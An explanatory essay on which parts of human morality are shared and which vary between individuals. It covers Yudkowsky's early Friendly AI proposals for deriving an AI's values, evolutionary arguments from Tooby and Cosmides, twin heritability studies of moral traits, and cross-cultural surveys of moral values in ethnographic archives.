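# Universal and individually varying parts of human morality, and the extrapolation of moral traits

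## What would it mean to separate shared morality from individual morality?

Moral psychologists study how people judge actions right or wrong, and how those judgements relate to what people do. They also study how much of this everyone has in common. Suppose two colleagues, Maria and Jon, earn the same salary and have similar expenses. Both think that helping a stranger in need is good, and both feel pleased after doing it. Maria gives away a third of her income each year, and Jon gives about one per cent. Most people would say that both of them care about strangers and that Maria cares more. They could be wrong, because they are assuming that the same kind of concern motivates both colleagues, that it varies in strength, and that its strength explains how much each gives.

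According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on morality, cognitive scientists mostly study morality descriptively. They ask what people consider good or bad, not what actually is. Separating the shared part of morality from the part that varies is also descriptive. But a proposal to raise Maria's concern for strangers past the level of any living person, because more of it would be better, depends on a normative claim that no survey of what people are like can settle. The subject therefore involves both psychology and metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

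### A mechanism, a pattern of judgement or a rule

People who call morality universal may be talking about a mechanism, a pattern of judgement or a specific rule. A mechanism is a part of the mind, such as the capacity to take pleasure in another person's relief. A pattern of judgement is a regularity in people's moral verdicts. It would be universal if, for example, people everywhere condemned a deliberate injury more than an accidental one. A rule is a specific requirement, such as a duty to give a tenth of one's income to the poor.

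A universal psychological mechanism need not produce universal behaviour. Singh (2025), writing on cultural universals in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that societies all over the world have lullabies, but the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost theirs after a series of population collapses. The psychology that lets people make and respond to lullabies still seems to be universal. One mechanism can also produce different results in different surroundings. Jealousy varies considerably in severity between societies, and part of that variation seems to follow how much parents invest in their children and how certain men can be of paternity.

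Inferring a shared part of the mind from a universal practice is no safer. A practice may exist in every society because it spread from one to the next, as domesticated dogs did, or because separate societies arrived at the same solution to the same problem. If anthropologists found a rule against theft everywhere they looked, that alone would be weak evidence for a part of the mind that forbids theft.

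The meaning of "universal" also depends on whether one counts societies or individuals. Singh separates absolute universals, which appear in all human populations, from near-universals, which appear in most, and statistical universals, which pass a threshold the researcher sets beforehand. Anthropologists usually test such claims by comparing societies, but a claim about shared moral machinery concerns individuals. The two counts can differ widely. Left-handedness, for example, occurs in every society but only in a minority of people.

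The most basic mechanism that people might share, among the candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, is the capacity for normative guidance, which is the capacity to be moved to act by a judgement about how people ought to act. This capacity may be too broad to count as moral. Machery and Mallon (2010), in *Evolution of Morality*, distinguished three versions of the claim that morality evolved, and found two fairly well supported and the strongest unsupported. A later paper with the same title, *Evolution of Morality* (2016), summarises their view: the evidence favours an evolved capacity for norms in general but does not establish a specifically moral one. Perhaps people share a readiness to follow norms, and morality is one of several ways they use it.

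### Traits, distributions and parameters

A moral trait is a lasting quantity on which people differ and which affects their moral judgement or conduct. Altruism is the usual example. The distribution of a trait is a record of how often each level of it occurs in a population, just as a distribution of heights gives the number of people at each height. A parameter is a number in a model that stands for the trait. In a simple model of altruism, a person values an outcome at

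own payoff + *a* × the other person's payoff

where *a* is the altruism weight. Someone with an *a* of 0 is selfish, and someone with an *a* of 1 counts a stranger's gain exactly as much as their own.

Suppose a gift costs the giver $10 and is worth $40 to the recipient. If *a* is the weight the giver puts on the recipient's benefit, the giver prefers to give when 40*a* is more than 10, or when *a* is above 0.25. If Jon's weight is 0.1 and Maria's is 0.5, Jon keeps the money and Maria gives. If the same gift costs only $2, the threshold falls to 0.05 and both give. Maria and Jon could therefore use the same formula, yet agree about cheap gifts and disagree about expensive ones, only because their weights differ.

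We cannot infer this weight from how much they give. Jon may give strangers the same weight as Maria does but think that charities waste most of what they receive. If he expects his $10 to do a stranger only $5 worth of good, a weight of 0.5 is not enough to make him give it. Or Maria may belong to a congregation that expects large gifts from its members. A difference in giving can come from the strength of a motive, a factual belief or a rule, and separating shared morality from individual morality requires telling these apart.

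### The three-layer picture

An early and explicit attempt to separate shared from individual morality came from outside academic psychology. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted to define what an artificial intelligence should aim at to benefit people and not harm them. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

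He pictured each human being as the sum of three layers. The bottom layer, which he called panhuman, consists of the complex adaptations that all people have unless they suffer from a neurological disorder. He thought that at least 99 per cent of people, and almost always more, have any given one of these adaptations. The middle layer, which he called Gaussian, covers quantities such as levels of ability or the intrinsic strength of an emotion. He held that these almost always follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle and few at either end. The top layer, personality, covers whatever has more structure than a number: beliefs, and the ideas that pass from one person to another, which he called memes.

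In a footnote he warned that abilities, rather than people, lie along a bell curve, because each person has many abilities. Maria could be far above average in generosity and slightly below average in honesty. In these terms, the colleagues' pleasure in helping would belong to the panhuman layer, its strength in each of them to the Gaussian layer, and Jon's opinion of charities to the personality layer.

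Yudkowsky also invented a case to show how much of a moral quarrel can lie in people's factual beliefs. On an imaginary planet, which side of the road people should drive on is a violent political issue. The Dexters want everyone on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left. Both want fewer accidents because they value human life, but they disagree about which side is safer. A visitor would see a shared value and a factual dispute, while the inhabitants would call the whole matter moral and choose sides by faction. Few real disputes divide so clearly into shared values and factual disagreements, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no interesting one that people had argued in those terms alone.

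He cited no study for the 99 per cent, and the exception for neurological disorders could make the claim circular. If a man counts as disordered *because* he feels nothing at another's pain, he can never be a counterexample to the claim that everyone feels something. The exception is harmless only if doctors can recognise the disorder by some other sign. A mechanism of zero strength also looks just like a missing one, so it can be hard to tell a difference of degree from a difference of kind in the cases where knowing would be most useful.

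### Atoms and molecules

Yudkowsky distinguished the layers because he wanted an AI's morality to rest on the panhuman and Gaussian layers, with nothing from the personality layer of the person who programmed it. He called this programmer independence. In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a mailing-list reply to a reader's questions about the work, Yudkowsky (2002) stated the problem it was meant to answer: "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?"

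He cared about this for two reasons. An advanced AI might last forever or make a choice whose effects do, and if small differences in its makers' values changed the result, the flaws of a few people would become permanent. The makers would also be acting on behalf of all humanity, and he thought that building their own moral outlook into the machine would be stealing something that belongs to everyone. He therefore proposed the Law of Programmer Symmetry, under which programmers should follow only a strategy that they would be comfortable seeing a different team follow.

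An AI has to learn its morality from somebody, and its programmers are the people available. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI start from the programmers' moral statements, model the thoughts that led to them, and then look for the causes of those thoughts. Most of what it finds will be peculiar to the individual, but some of the causes may be emotions that nearly everyone has. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that an emotion is triggered by a certain kind of thought in a certain context and changes how that thought feels, so that the thought of helping someone becomes joyful. An emotion like this is an "atom" of morality, and so is empathy, the act of putting oneself in another's place. A person's moral judgements are "molecules", which are very complex and reflect the particular person who makes them.

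The path from atom to molecule can be indirect. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer whose childhood joy in helping had led to a philosophy of altruism that applies even when the joy is absent. If Maria were such a person, she would have the same atom as Jon, perhaps at the same strength, and would differ from him only in what she had built from it. It would then be false to say that both of them care and Maria cares more, although their bank records would be consistent with that claim.

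Next the AI has to choose a strength for the atom, since the programmer's own strength depends on who happened to get the job. Yudkowsky thought the strength probably follows a bell curve. The AI could use the average or, having judged that more altruism is better, a value from the far right of the curve, a value beyond the curve, or the maximum if that turned out to work. (He had already written in 2001 of turning good abilities up to the end of the graph or well past it.) He also described a test in which the AI replaces the programmer's setting with the maximum and works out the resulting moral philosophy. If the programmers recognise that philosophy as stronger and more altruistic than their own, the AI may conclude that their statements are moral because they are altruistic. Until then, altruism had mattered to the AI only because it played a part in those statements.

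This test is weaker than it looks, because the programmers judge the amplified philosophy by the ordinary sympathies they already have, and only on the cases they happen to think of. They also still decide what counts as an improvement, a role Yudkowsky wanted to take away from them. However, he intended this as a temporary stage and expected the AI's moral judgement to surpass theirs in time.

Psychologists never adopted the scheme as a theory of morality, and its author gave it up. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced it with a new definition and wrote that his younger self had not come close to getting the theory right. On his homepage, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor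 called the 2001 work obsolete, while others still recommended it, partly for its many specific suggestions. The work remains useful as a statement of the problem because Yudkowsky set out in one place, precisely enough that it could be wrong, what a person would have to believe to extract a common morality from a varied population.

### Turning a trait up, or asking what someone would want

Imagining a mind more altruistic than any human is an example of trait extrapolation, which means setting a trait at a level beyond any observed in humans and asking what follows. By 2004 Yudkowsky had turned to idealisation, which defines what people value by what they would want under better conditions. In his version, coherent extrapolated volition, those conditions are that people know more, think faster and are more like the people they wish they were.

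Someone applying trait extrapolation to Jon would replace his weight of 0.1 with one higher than any living person's and calculate what such a being would do, without asking Jon what he wants. Someone applying idealisation would leave the weight alone, tell Jon what his money could achieve, give him time to think, and find out what he then wants. He may decide that he should have been giving far more, or that one per cent was about right.

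Yudkowsky explained in 2004 why he would not simply boost the good emotions. Anyone who biased the procedure towards compassion and left hatred out would already have judged, using a human mind, that compassion is good and hatred bad. Yudkowsky preferred to extrapolate that judgement itself, as part of people's wish to be better, and use it to determine which emotions to strengthen.

Idealisation can still change the level of a trait. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Because Fred hopes to lose his hatred, Yudkowsky imagines him with less of it, finds that this calmer Fred is horrified by the plan, and concludes that Fred does not really want to kill Steve. Yudkowsky also considered raising a trait. One of his fallbacks was to idealise a generic human with an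 initial push towards altruism.

So the two procedures can arrive at the same altruism weight, but with different justifications. In trait extrapolation, someone must say in advance which traits are good. In idealisation, the idealised people decide that, and their answer may be unpleasant. Yudkowsky thought it a real possibility that a selfish majority would outvote those who care about fairness. The move to idealisation also changed what he wanted to pool. In 2001 he had proposed superposing panhuman dispositions, but in the later *What I Think, If Not Why* he spoke of superposing humanity's possible reflective equilibria, the states in which a person's principles and verdicts on particular cases fit one another.

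### The claims that need testing

Without its computing, the picture of 2001 and 2002 comes down to four claims about people.

1. A shared component exists. Yudkowsky held that *some* set of panhuman characteristics underlies moral thinking and did not argue for any particular set, which makes the claim safe and hard to test. A testable version has to name a mechanism and count the individuals who have it.

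2. The rest varies by degree. This requires that everyone has a place on the same scales, and personality research gives some reason for doubt. Psychologists have found five main dimensions of personality again and again in wealthy industrial countries, but among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, traits cluster along two, as Singh reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Beliefs and rules, moreover, are not amounts of anything.

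3. Pooling people isolates the shared part. Yudkowsky expected that if one superposed the dispositions of all humanity, the common ones would add up and the self-centred ones would cancel. They cancel only if they point in different directions.

4. Good traits can be turned up. For this the trait must have levels beyond the human range, and it must still be good when it gets there.

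## Why might evolution make moral machinery universal but its strength variable?

An argument from evolutionary biology supports something close to Yudkowsky's lower two layers, in which nearly everyone has the machinery but its strengths differ from person to person. John Tooby, an anthropologist, and Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, set out the argument in detail in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They helped to found evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection, and they wanted to explain how people can all be genetically different and still have one human nature. Their argument is about the mind in general, so it applies to morality only if some part of morality is the kind of thing they describe.

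### The recombination argument

An adaptation is a feature that natural selection built because it helped our ancestors or their relatives reproduce. A complex adaptation has many parts that depend on one another. The female reproductive system, for example, includes a uterus, fallopian tubes, hormone receptors in the brain and a system for producing milk. Thousands of genes must act in coordination to build it.

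Sexual reproduction keeps breaking up the sets of genes that build complex designs, because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. If some people had the genes for one complex design and others had the genes for a different one, their children would inherit parts of both designs, and neither would work. The genes for a complex design can depend on one another only if almost everyone has all of them.

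Suppose that a mechanism for feeling concern at another person's pain needs 20 genes, that people have each gene independently of the others, and that the mechanism fails if any gene is missing. If half of all people have each gene, the chance of having all 20 is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If 99 per cent of people have each gene, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. For 99 per cent of people to have the mechanism, as Yudkowsky assumed for panhuman adaptations, each gene would have to occur in about 99.95 per cent of people.

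Rare genes of this kind would also tend to stay rare. Even if half the population carried each gene, one that is useful only alongside the other 19 would help about one in 500,000 of its carriers, so natural selection would hardly favour it. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve one gene at a time, with each new gene adding to a design that is already common.

The calculation is simplified. People have two copies of most genes, and one working copy is often enough. If the working version makes up half of all copies, three-quarters of people have at least one, and the chance of having all 20 rises from one in a million to about 0.3 per cent, which is still far too low to build an organ reliably. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome also tend to be inherited together, although Tooby and Cosmides said that nobody had observed this for as many as 20 interacting genes in humans.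 The most important assumption is that one missing gene ruins everything, when in a real mechanism it might only weaken the response. The more missing parts a mechanism can tolerate, the more genetic variation it can carry, and that variation will appear as differences in strength.

Stomachs vary in this way. Nearly everyone's stomach has the same parts in the same places, but stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity. A gene that makes the stomach slightly more acidic does little harm in whichever body it ends up, so recombination doesn't stop it from persisting. Tooby and Cosmides thought that people also share a complex mechanism for regulating aggression, and that some have a "shorter fuse" because genetic differences change the point at which it switches on. Similarly, Maria's and Jon's genes might well give them different levels of concern for strangers, but would be very unlikely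 to give them separately designed consciences.

Thresholds also help explain why people can easily mistake a weak mechanism for a missing one. If two people see the same snake and only one develops a phobia, both may still have the same fear mechanism.

Natural selection usually removes genetic variation, because the better version of a gene spreads until everyone has it. Yet much variation remains. Some of it comes from new mutations, and Tooby and Cosmides attributed much of the rest to parasites, which evolve quickly and adapt to the most common proteins in their hosts, so people with rare proteins are safer. They compared this to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The occupants would notice little difference, but termites that had eaten the wooden house could not move on to the brick one. Varied proteins would also cause small differences in the brain,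 so some of the variation in moral emotions might be a side effect of resistance to disease. Tooby and Cosmides had no measurements of moral emotions to test this.

They also expected variation to build up in the traits where it affects reproduction least. By this reasoning, wide variation in altruism would suggest either that its exact level made little difference to our ancestors' reproduction or that no single level was best.

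### The popular version and its critics

Yudkowsky (2008) brought the argument to a wider audience in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. In his example, an adaptation needs six genes and each occurs in 10 per cent of the population, so only one individual in a million has the whole set. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, he wrote, but both have wings. The only exception he allowed was that men and women could have different emotional makeups where selection had pushed the sexes in opposite directions, because neither sex can replace the other.

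The exception shows how two complex designs can coexist in one species. Men and women have almost all the same genes, including those needed to develop as either sex. One gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch that determines which sex develops, and recombination cannot break up a switch that consists of one gene. Tooby and Cosmides accepted in 1990 that other such switches were possible, though they expected few of them in human personality.

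The philosopher David Buller (2006), writing in *Evolutionary Psychology*, argued that humans could have adaptive differences that depend on single genes, as a small marine crustacean does. Its males come in three sizes, each with its own way of mating. Large males guard groups of females inside sponges, small ones sneak past the guards, and medium ones imitate females to get in. All three have equal reproductive success, and biologists have identified the genes behind them. The example refutes the claim that recombination forces every member of a species, or every member of one sex, to have the same design. It is a weaker objection to the 1990 version, which allowed for switches, and it provides no evidence that humans have a moral switch.

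Tooby and Cosmides had argued that since an anatomy textbook describes people from all over the world, psychological mechanisms should be universal too. Buller objected to this as well, because everyone can have a brain with two hemispheres and a cortex without having the same small circuits inside it. This is a serious gap in their argument, since a mechanism for guilt or fairness would be one of those small circuits. The recombination argument applies to such a mechanism only if the mechanism is complex and building it depends on many genes that have to work together.

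Another dispute is about how quickly minds can evolve. Tooby and Cosmides held that people still have minds adapted to life as hunter-gatherers, because the roughly 400 generations since the last ice age are too few to build a complex new adaptation. Small changes can spread much faster. In an experiment Buller described, biologists moved guppies to streams with fewer predators, and within 18 generations the guppies' descendants matured later and had fewer, larger young. In humans, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread after people began to keep cattle. Complex machinery can also be lost faster than it is built, as in fish that have gone blind in dark caves. So the strength of a moral emotion could have shifted in some populations even if its basic design had not. Tooby and Cosmides themselves thought the best threshold for anger was unlikely to be the same everywhere. They also noted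 that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, but this is an average over all genes, so it doesn't show what happened to any particular trait.

### Could selection maintain several moral types?

Dean (2012), in *Evolution and Moral Diversity*, argued that evolution kept several psychological types with different moral leanings because human social life was too changeable for any one type to do well in all of it. He attributed this to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is.

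The hawk-dove game, a standard model in biology, shows how this works. Two animals meet over food worth 4 points. A hawk fights for it, and a dove retreats from a hawk but shares with another dove. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4 points and the dove gets none. Two doves get 2 each. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning 4 points or losing 10 to injury, so each loses 3 on average.

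| Share of hawks | Average for a hawk | Average for a dove |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | −0.9 | 0.6 |

Hawks increase in number when they are rare, because they mostly meet doves and do better than doves do, and decrease when they are common, because they mostly injure one another. The population settles at 40 per cent hawks. Selection maintains both types because neither does better at every frequency.

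Dean thought that cooperation works in a similar way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but either can gain more in a single round by exploiting the other. Cheats can easily exploit a population that always cooperates. Simulations often end in a changing mixture of strategies, and in one of them a core of very cooperative strategies survived because more suspicious ones surrounded and protected it. Trusting people and people who are quick to punish might need each other in the same way.

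Dean's evidence that moral types exist in humans was indirect. He relied on research into political attitudes, since many of these concern fairness, punishment or the treatment of outsiders. In the American studies he reviewed, people who were more open to new experience tended to hold liberal views, and more conscientious people tended to hold conservative ones. He suggested that temperament affects how dangerous the world seems, and so what people think is right. If so, a frightened person and a calm one may share a concern for safety but disagree about how much danger there is. Dean acknowledged that the link between psychological variation and moral diversity still needed testing.

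The game also doesn't distinguish a population in which 40 per cent of members are hawks for life from one in which every member plays hawk in 40 per cent of its encounters, because the payoffs are the same. Tooby and Cosmides set three conditions for accepting that personality types are alternative strategies: the traits of each type must fit together in a useful way, each type must do worse as it becomes more common, and the predicted mixture of types must match the actual one. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that met all three, and Dean did not show that a moral trait does.

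Even if Dean is right, his types could share the same machinery. Frequency-dependent selection could maintain a range of settings on one mechanism, such as high and low thresholds for trusting strangers. Whether real traits form separate types or a continuous range is a statistical question. The types would seriously conflict with a shared human nature only if each had its own complex design. Recombination makes that unlikely, unless everyone has the genes to build every design and a simple switch chooses between them.

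### One design, different adults

The switch can also be environmental. Every alligator egg has the genes to produce either sex, and the egg's temperature determines whether the young is male or female. This is a conditional strategy, in which one shared design produces different results in different circumstances.

Tooby and Cosmides expected human personality to depend on such cues more often than on genetic switches, because a genetic switch is set at conception, before the individual has any experience of its environment. Whether aggression benefits someone depends on whether the people around them exploit the peaceful or punish aggression. They suggested that violence at home gives a child evidence about the wider society and might lower the child's threshold for aggression for life, and they offered this as an explanation of why abused children are more often aggressive as adults. However,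 violent parents may also pass on genes that make aggression more likely, so the association alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Suppose that everyone is born with the rule "give strangers more weight if people around you return favours". Maria grew up in a town where neighbours repaid one another, and Jon in one where they cheated. The same rule could give her an altruism weight of 0.5 and him a weight of 0.1. If they had been swapped as babies, Jon might have had the higher weight instead. A psychologist who measured everyone in both towns would find that altruism varied, but none of the variation would come from differences in the inborn rule.

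Dean accepted that people adapt to their surroundings but thought that adapting has drawbacks, since finding out what others are like takes time and energy, and some of them will try to deceive. Where one response nearly always works, an individual with a fixed disposition can do better than one who keeps checking. Evolutionary theory therefore allows fixed differences, flexible ones and mixtures of the two, and only evidence about a particular trait can show which applies.

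### Heritability measures differences

A trait shaped by evolution can have low heritability. Heritability is the fraction of the *differences* in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences between its members. It does not measure how much of the trait comes from genes. People have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of having two legs is about zero, because nearly everyone is born with two and there are hardly any differences for genes to explain. Similarly, if everyone had exactly the same capacity for guilt, its heritability would be zero, however much evolution had shaped it.

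Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins have practically all their genes in common, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes are the likely reason, provided that families do not treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect it. A simple estimate is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

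If the correlation is 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, heritability is 50 per cent. If the correlations are 0.50 and 0.45, heritability is only 10 per cent, because fraternal twins are almost as alike as identical ones, and the home they share probably explains most of the resemblance. In both examples, the remaining 50 per cent counts as individual environment, which covers whatever makes identical twins differ from each other, including measurement errors such as a twin misreading a question.

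A high heritability estimate does not show that genes act directly on the mechanism being studied. Tooby and Cosmides imagined that everyone follows the rule "be aggressive when aggression is likely to work". Stronger people would then be more aggressive, and since strength is partly heritable, aggressiveness would be too. They called this reactive heritability. The rule itself would have a heritability of zero because it would be the same in everyone.

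### Twin studies of moral traits

Much of the twin research on morality has used moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement rests on at least five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory predicts that differences in these concerns are partly heritable, but the early evidence was against it. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) noted that the only direct test published until then had found little sign of genetic influence. Jonathan Haidt, one of the theory's founders, had reviewed an earlier version of that test for a journal, and he posted his review on the website for his book *The Righteous Mind*. He objected that the first questionnaire the twins received measured the foundations too poorly to support the conclusion. The objection is fair in principle, because random measurement error makes identical twins look less alike and so lowers the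 heritability estimate. Such error can explain the negative result, but a better test would be needed to show that the differences are heritable.

Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, ran two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. They used models that estimate a common factor from several related answers, which reduces the effect of errors in any one answer. The first study found that two broad factors were significantly heritable. One covers care and fairness, which protect individuals, and the other covers loyalty, authority and purity, which bind groups. Zakharin and Bates concluded that the foundations are strongly heritable.

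Timothy Bates later studied a trait closer to the altruism weight. He analysed the answers of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia to the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reported in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* for the news site PsyPost. This questionnaire measures impartial beneficence, the belief that we should promote everyone's wellbeing without favouring anyone, and instrumental harm, a willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. Heritability was 58 per cent for impartial beneficence, 42 per cent for instrumental harm and 52 per cent for the whole scale. Growing up in the same home made little difference. The genetic influences on the two parts were largely separate, so raising a person's impartial concern would not necessarily make them more willing to sacrifice others.

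In 2001 Yudkowsky assumed that genes and environment each account for about half of human differences. This was a good guess for the Australian twins, but the environmental half seems to include very little of what people usually mean by upbringing, and some of it is measurement error. The figures also come from questionnaire answers in one country. The genetic share could be smaller in a population where children grew up in more varied conditions, even if every gene worked the same way.

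The 58 per cent figure concerns why people differ. It doesn't mean that Maria owes 58 per cent of her generosity to her genes, because one person's generosity can't be divided that way. The figure also doesn't show whether people share a mechanism for impartial concern. These numbers could come from either a universal mechanism with variable settings or a loose collection of temperaments and beliefs that happen to affect how people answer the questions.

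### The argument needs a moral adaptation

The recombination argument is strong when applied to a complex adaptation. If natural selection built an intricate mechanism for moral judgement, nearly everyone should have its basic design, perhaps with a few versions that a switch or an early experience selects. But Machery and Mallon found that the evidence does not establish a specifically moral adaptation. Most people can learn to read using complex machinery for vision and language, none of which evolved for reading. Morality could similarly depend on machinery that evolved for other purposes.

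Buller argued that specialised brain circuits come mostly from experience acting on a flexible brain, guided by a few inborn biases. Newborns, for example, prefer to look at any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and the ability to recognise faces develops gradually from there. Concern for others could start from a bias just as simple, such as paying attention to crying. Nearly everyone might have that bias, but the moral mechanism they have as adults could still depend heavily on where they grew up.

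Even a complex mechanism that evolved for morality need not contain any particular moral belief. A mechanism for learning and enforcing norms would work equally well in a society that requires people to give a tenth of their income to strangers and in one that regards such gifts as stealing from the family. Researchers have to ask people in both societies whether they would condemn a deliberate injury more than an accidental one, because genetics cannot answer that question.

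## Which moral judgements recur across societies?

Anthropologists have described the moral rules of several hundred societies, and their books are the easiest place to look for judgements that recur. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the records of 60 societies to test the theory of morality-as-cooperation.

According to this theory, moral rules solve problems that arise whenever people could gain by working together or by avoiding a fight. Two families who want the same field can fight over it, divide it, or accept that whoever was there first keeps it. The last two correspond to moral rules about fairness and property. Using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, Curry and colleagues derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours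 and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Bravery and deference are included because a contest harms both sides less if the weaker side backs down than if they fight. The theory predicts that people in every society will regard all seven as morally good.

The records came from the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of how particular peoples live. The 60 societies form a standard sample from six regions of the world. Each has at least 1,200 pages in the archive and was studied by at least one professional who lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The team collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two authors read them all and kept 1,426 that seemed relevant, which a third reader who did not know the hypothesis then coded. 761 paragraphs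 contained 962 moral evaluations of the seven behaviours, and all but one were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the victim. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

The coders found praise for respecting property in 54 societies, for helping relatives in 47 and for fairly dividing disputed resources in only nine. Much of this variation reflects what ethnographers happened to write down, since the coders found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. The figure for fairness is low partly because they counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute and left out general praise of sharing.

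### How much 60 societies can rule out

These results show a pattern of judgement across societies, not individuals. They are strong evidence against John Locke's view, quoted by Curry and colleagues, that nearly every moral rule is condemned by some society. They are weaker evidence that no exceptions exist. Suppose the 47 societies that praise helping relatives were a random and independent sample, and that ethnographers would have noticed if people condemned it. If 6 per cent of all societies condemned it, a sample of 47 would include none of them about one time in 20. For fairness, where the sample is only nine societies, the chance of missing every exception would be about the same if 28 per cent condemned it.

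The societies are not independent either, since customs spread from one to the next. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Spreading the 60 sampled societies across the world reduces the problem but, as Curry and colleagues acknowledged, does not remove it. Of the 11 societies in their Mediterranean region, which stretches from Scotland to Somalia, seven are mostly Muslim: the Hausa, Kanuri, Kurds, Libyan Bedouin, Shluh, Somali and Wolof. If all seven condemn theft, one religious tradition may account for much of the agreement. If the 47 societies that praise helping relatives provided only as much evidence as 15 independent ones, the upper limit on the share of exceptions would rise from 6 to about 18 per cent.

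*Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in divine punishment in 15 cultures, notes that archives of this kind also have systematically missing information, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories.

### What it means to code a behaviour as "good"

A coder could record a behaviour as good on evidence as slight as the words "property rights" or "family loyalty". This makes sense for finding out whether anyone condemns the behaviour, but it reveals little about what people require of one another.

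The categories were also broad. Reciprocity included taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that demands revenge and one that prizes forgiveness would both count as valuing it. Respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least", which permits stealing from other groups. Curry and colleagues noted that societies differed considerably in who could own property and what they could own, including whether they could own other people, so agreement that property deserves respect can be real but very limited.

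The study coded only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly. A society in which everyone gave like Maria and one in which everyone gave like Jon would both be recorded as approving of help to group members. The coding also could not capture disagreement within a society, because an ethnographer usually reports what "the Bemba" value and not how many of them value it. In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentioned utilitarians who deny that relatives have any special claim on us and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are outliers, and wondered whether they might be at the tails of a normal distribution of moral beliefs. That may be right, but testing it would require a survey of individuals.

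Bloom also asked what would refute the theory. Curry and colleagues hold that people condemn cooperative behaviour only when it interferes with a greater form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank. They explained the Chuuk exception similarly, saying that displaying dominance had taken priority over respect for property. The explanation is plausible, but a theory that treats every counterexample as a conflict between two of its own values is hard to test unless it can predict which value will take priority.

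Even a perfect result would not show that morality is only about cooperation, because the coders looked only for seven cooperative behaviours. Bloom pointed to rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, in another comment, pointed to the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which people have obeyed even when starving. Curry and colleagues suggested that Hindus may protect cows as members of the family, or as a mark of group identity. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review of the field, objects that the theory neglects disgust. One remedy is to start from what people prohibit instead of from a theory. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* did this with inventories of acts that traditional societies believed would bring divine punishment, on the grounds that existing frameworks may not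 cover the full range of non-Western moral concerns.

### Counting words in 256 societies

Hand-coding is slow, so *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) analyses the archive by computer. The researchers compiled 14 word lists, a virtue list and a vice list for each of the seven areas. For property, the virtue list includes "ownership" and "birthright", and the vice list includes "bandit" and "defraud". A program then calculated the percentage of words from each list in each of 9,653 paragraphs about 256 societies, including the original 60.

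The team fitted a statistical model to the earlier hand-coding and used it to decide, from these percentages, whether a paragraph contained a moral value. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | By hand, 60 societies | By machine, same 60 | By machine, other 196 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
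| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The machine found far too much. It agreed with the human coders on about 80 per cent of paragraphs, which sounds good until one considers how rare the values were. For family values, the human coders had marked 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The machine found 110 of these but also marked 469 others, so fewer than one in five of its positive verdicts were correct. A program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the human coders 94 per cent of the time. (The bravery figures are not strictly comparable, because the machine's list also covered generosity.)

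Alfano and colleagues reasoned that since word frequencies were similar in the old and new societies, the machine probably overestimated by a similar amount in both, so the true frequencies should be similar too. This reasoning is sensible but could be wrong. The machine's figure is lower in the new societies for all seven values, perhaps because many of those societies have thinner records. Word counts also don't show whether a text says "helping your family is good" or "helping your family is bad", so the larger study could not repeat the test in which 961 of 962 verdicts were positive. It does provide evidence that people discuss these subjects in moral terms almost everywhere, with only small differences between regions or between farmers, herders and hunter-gatherers.

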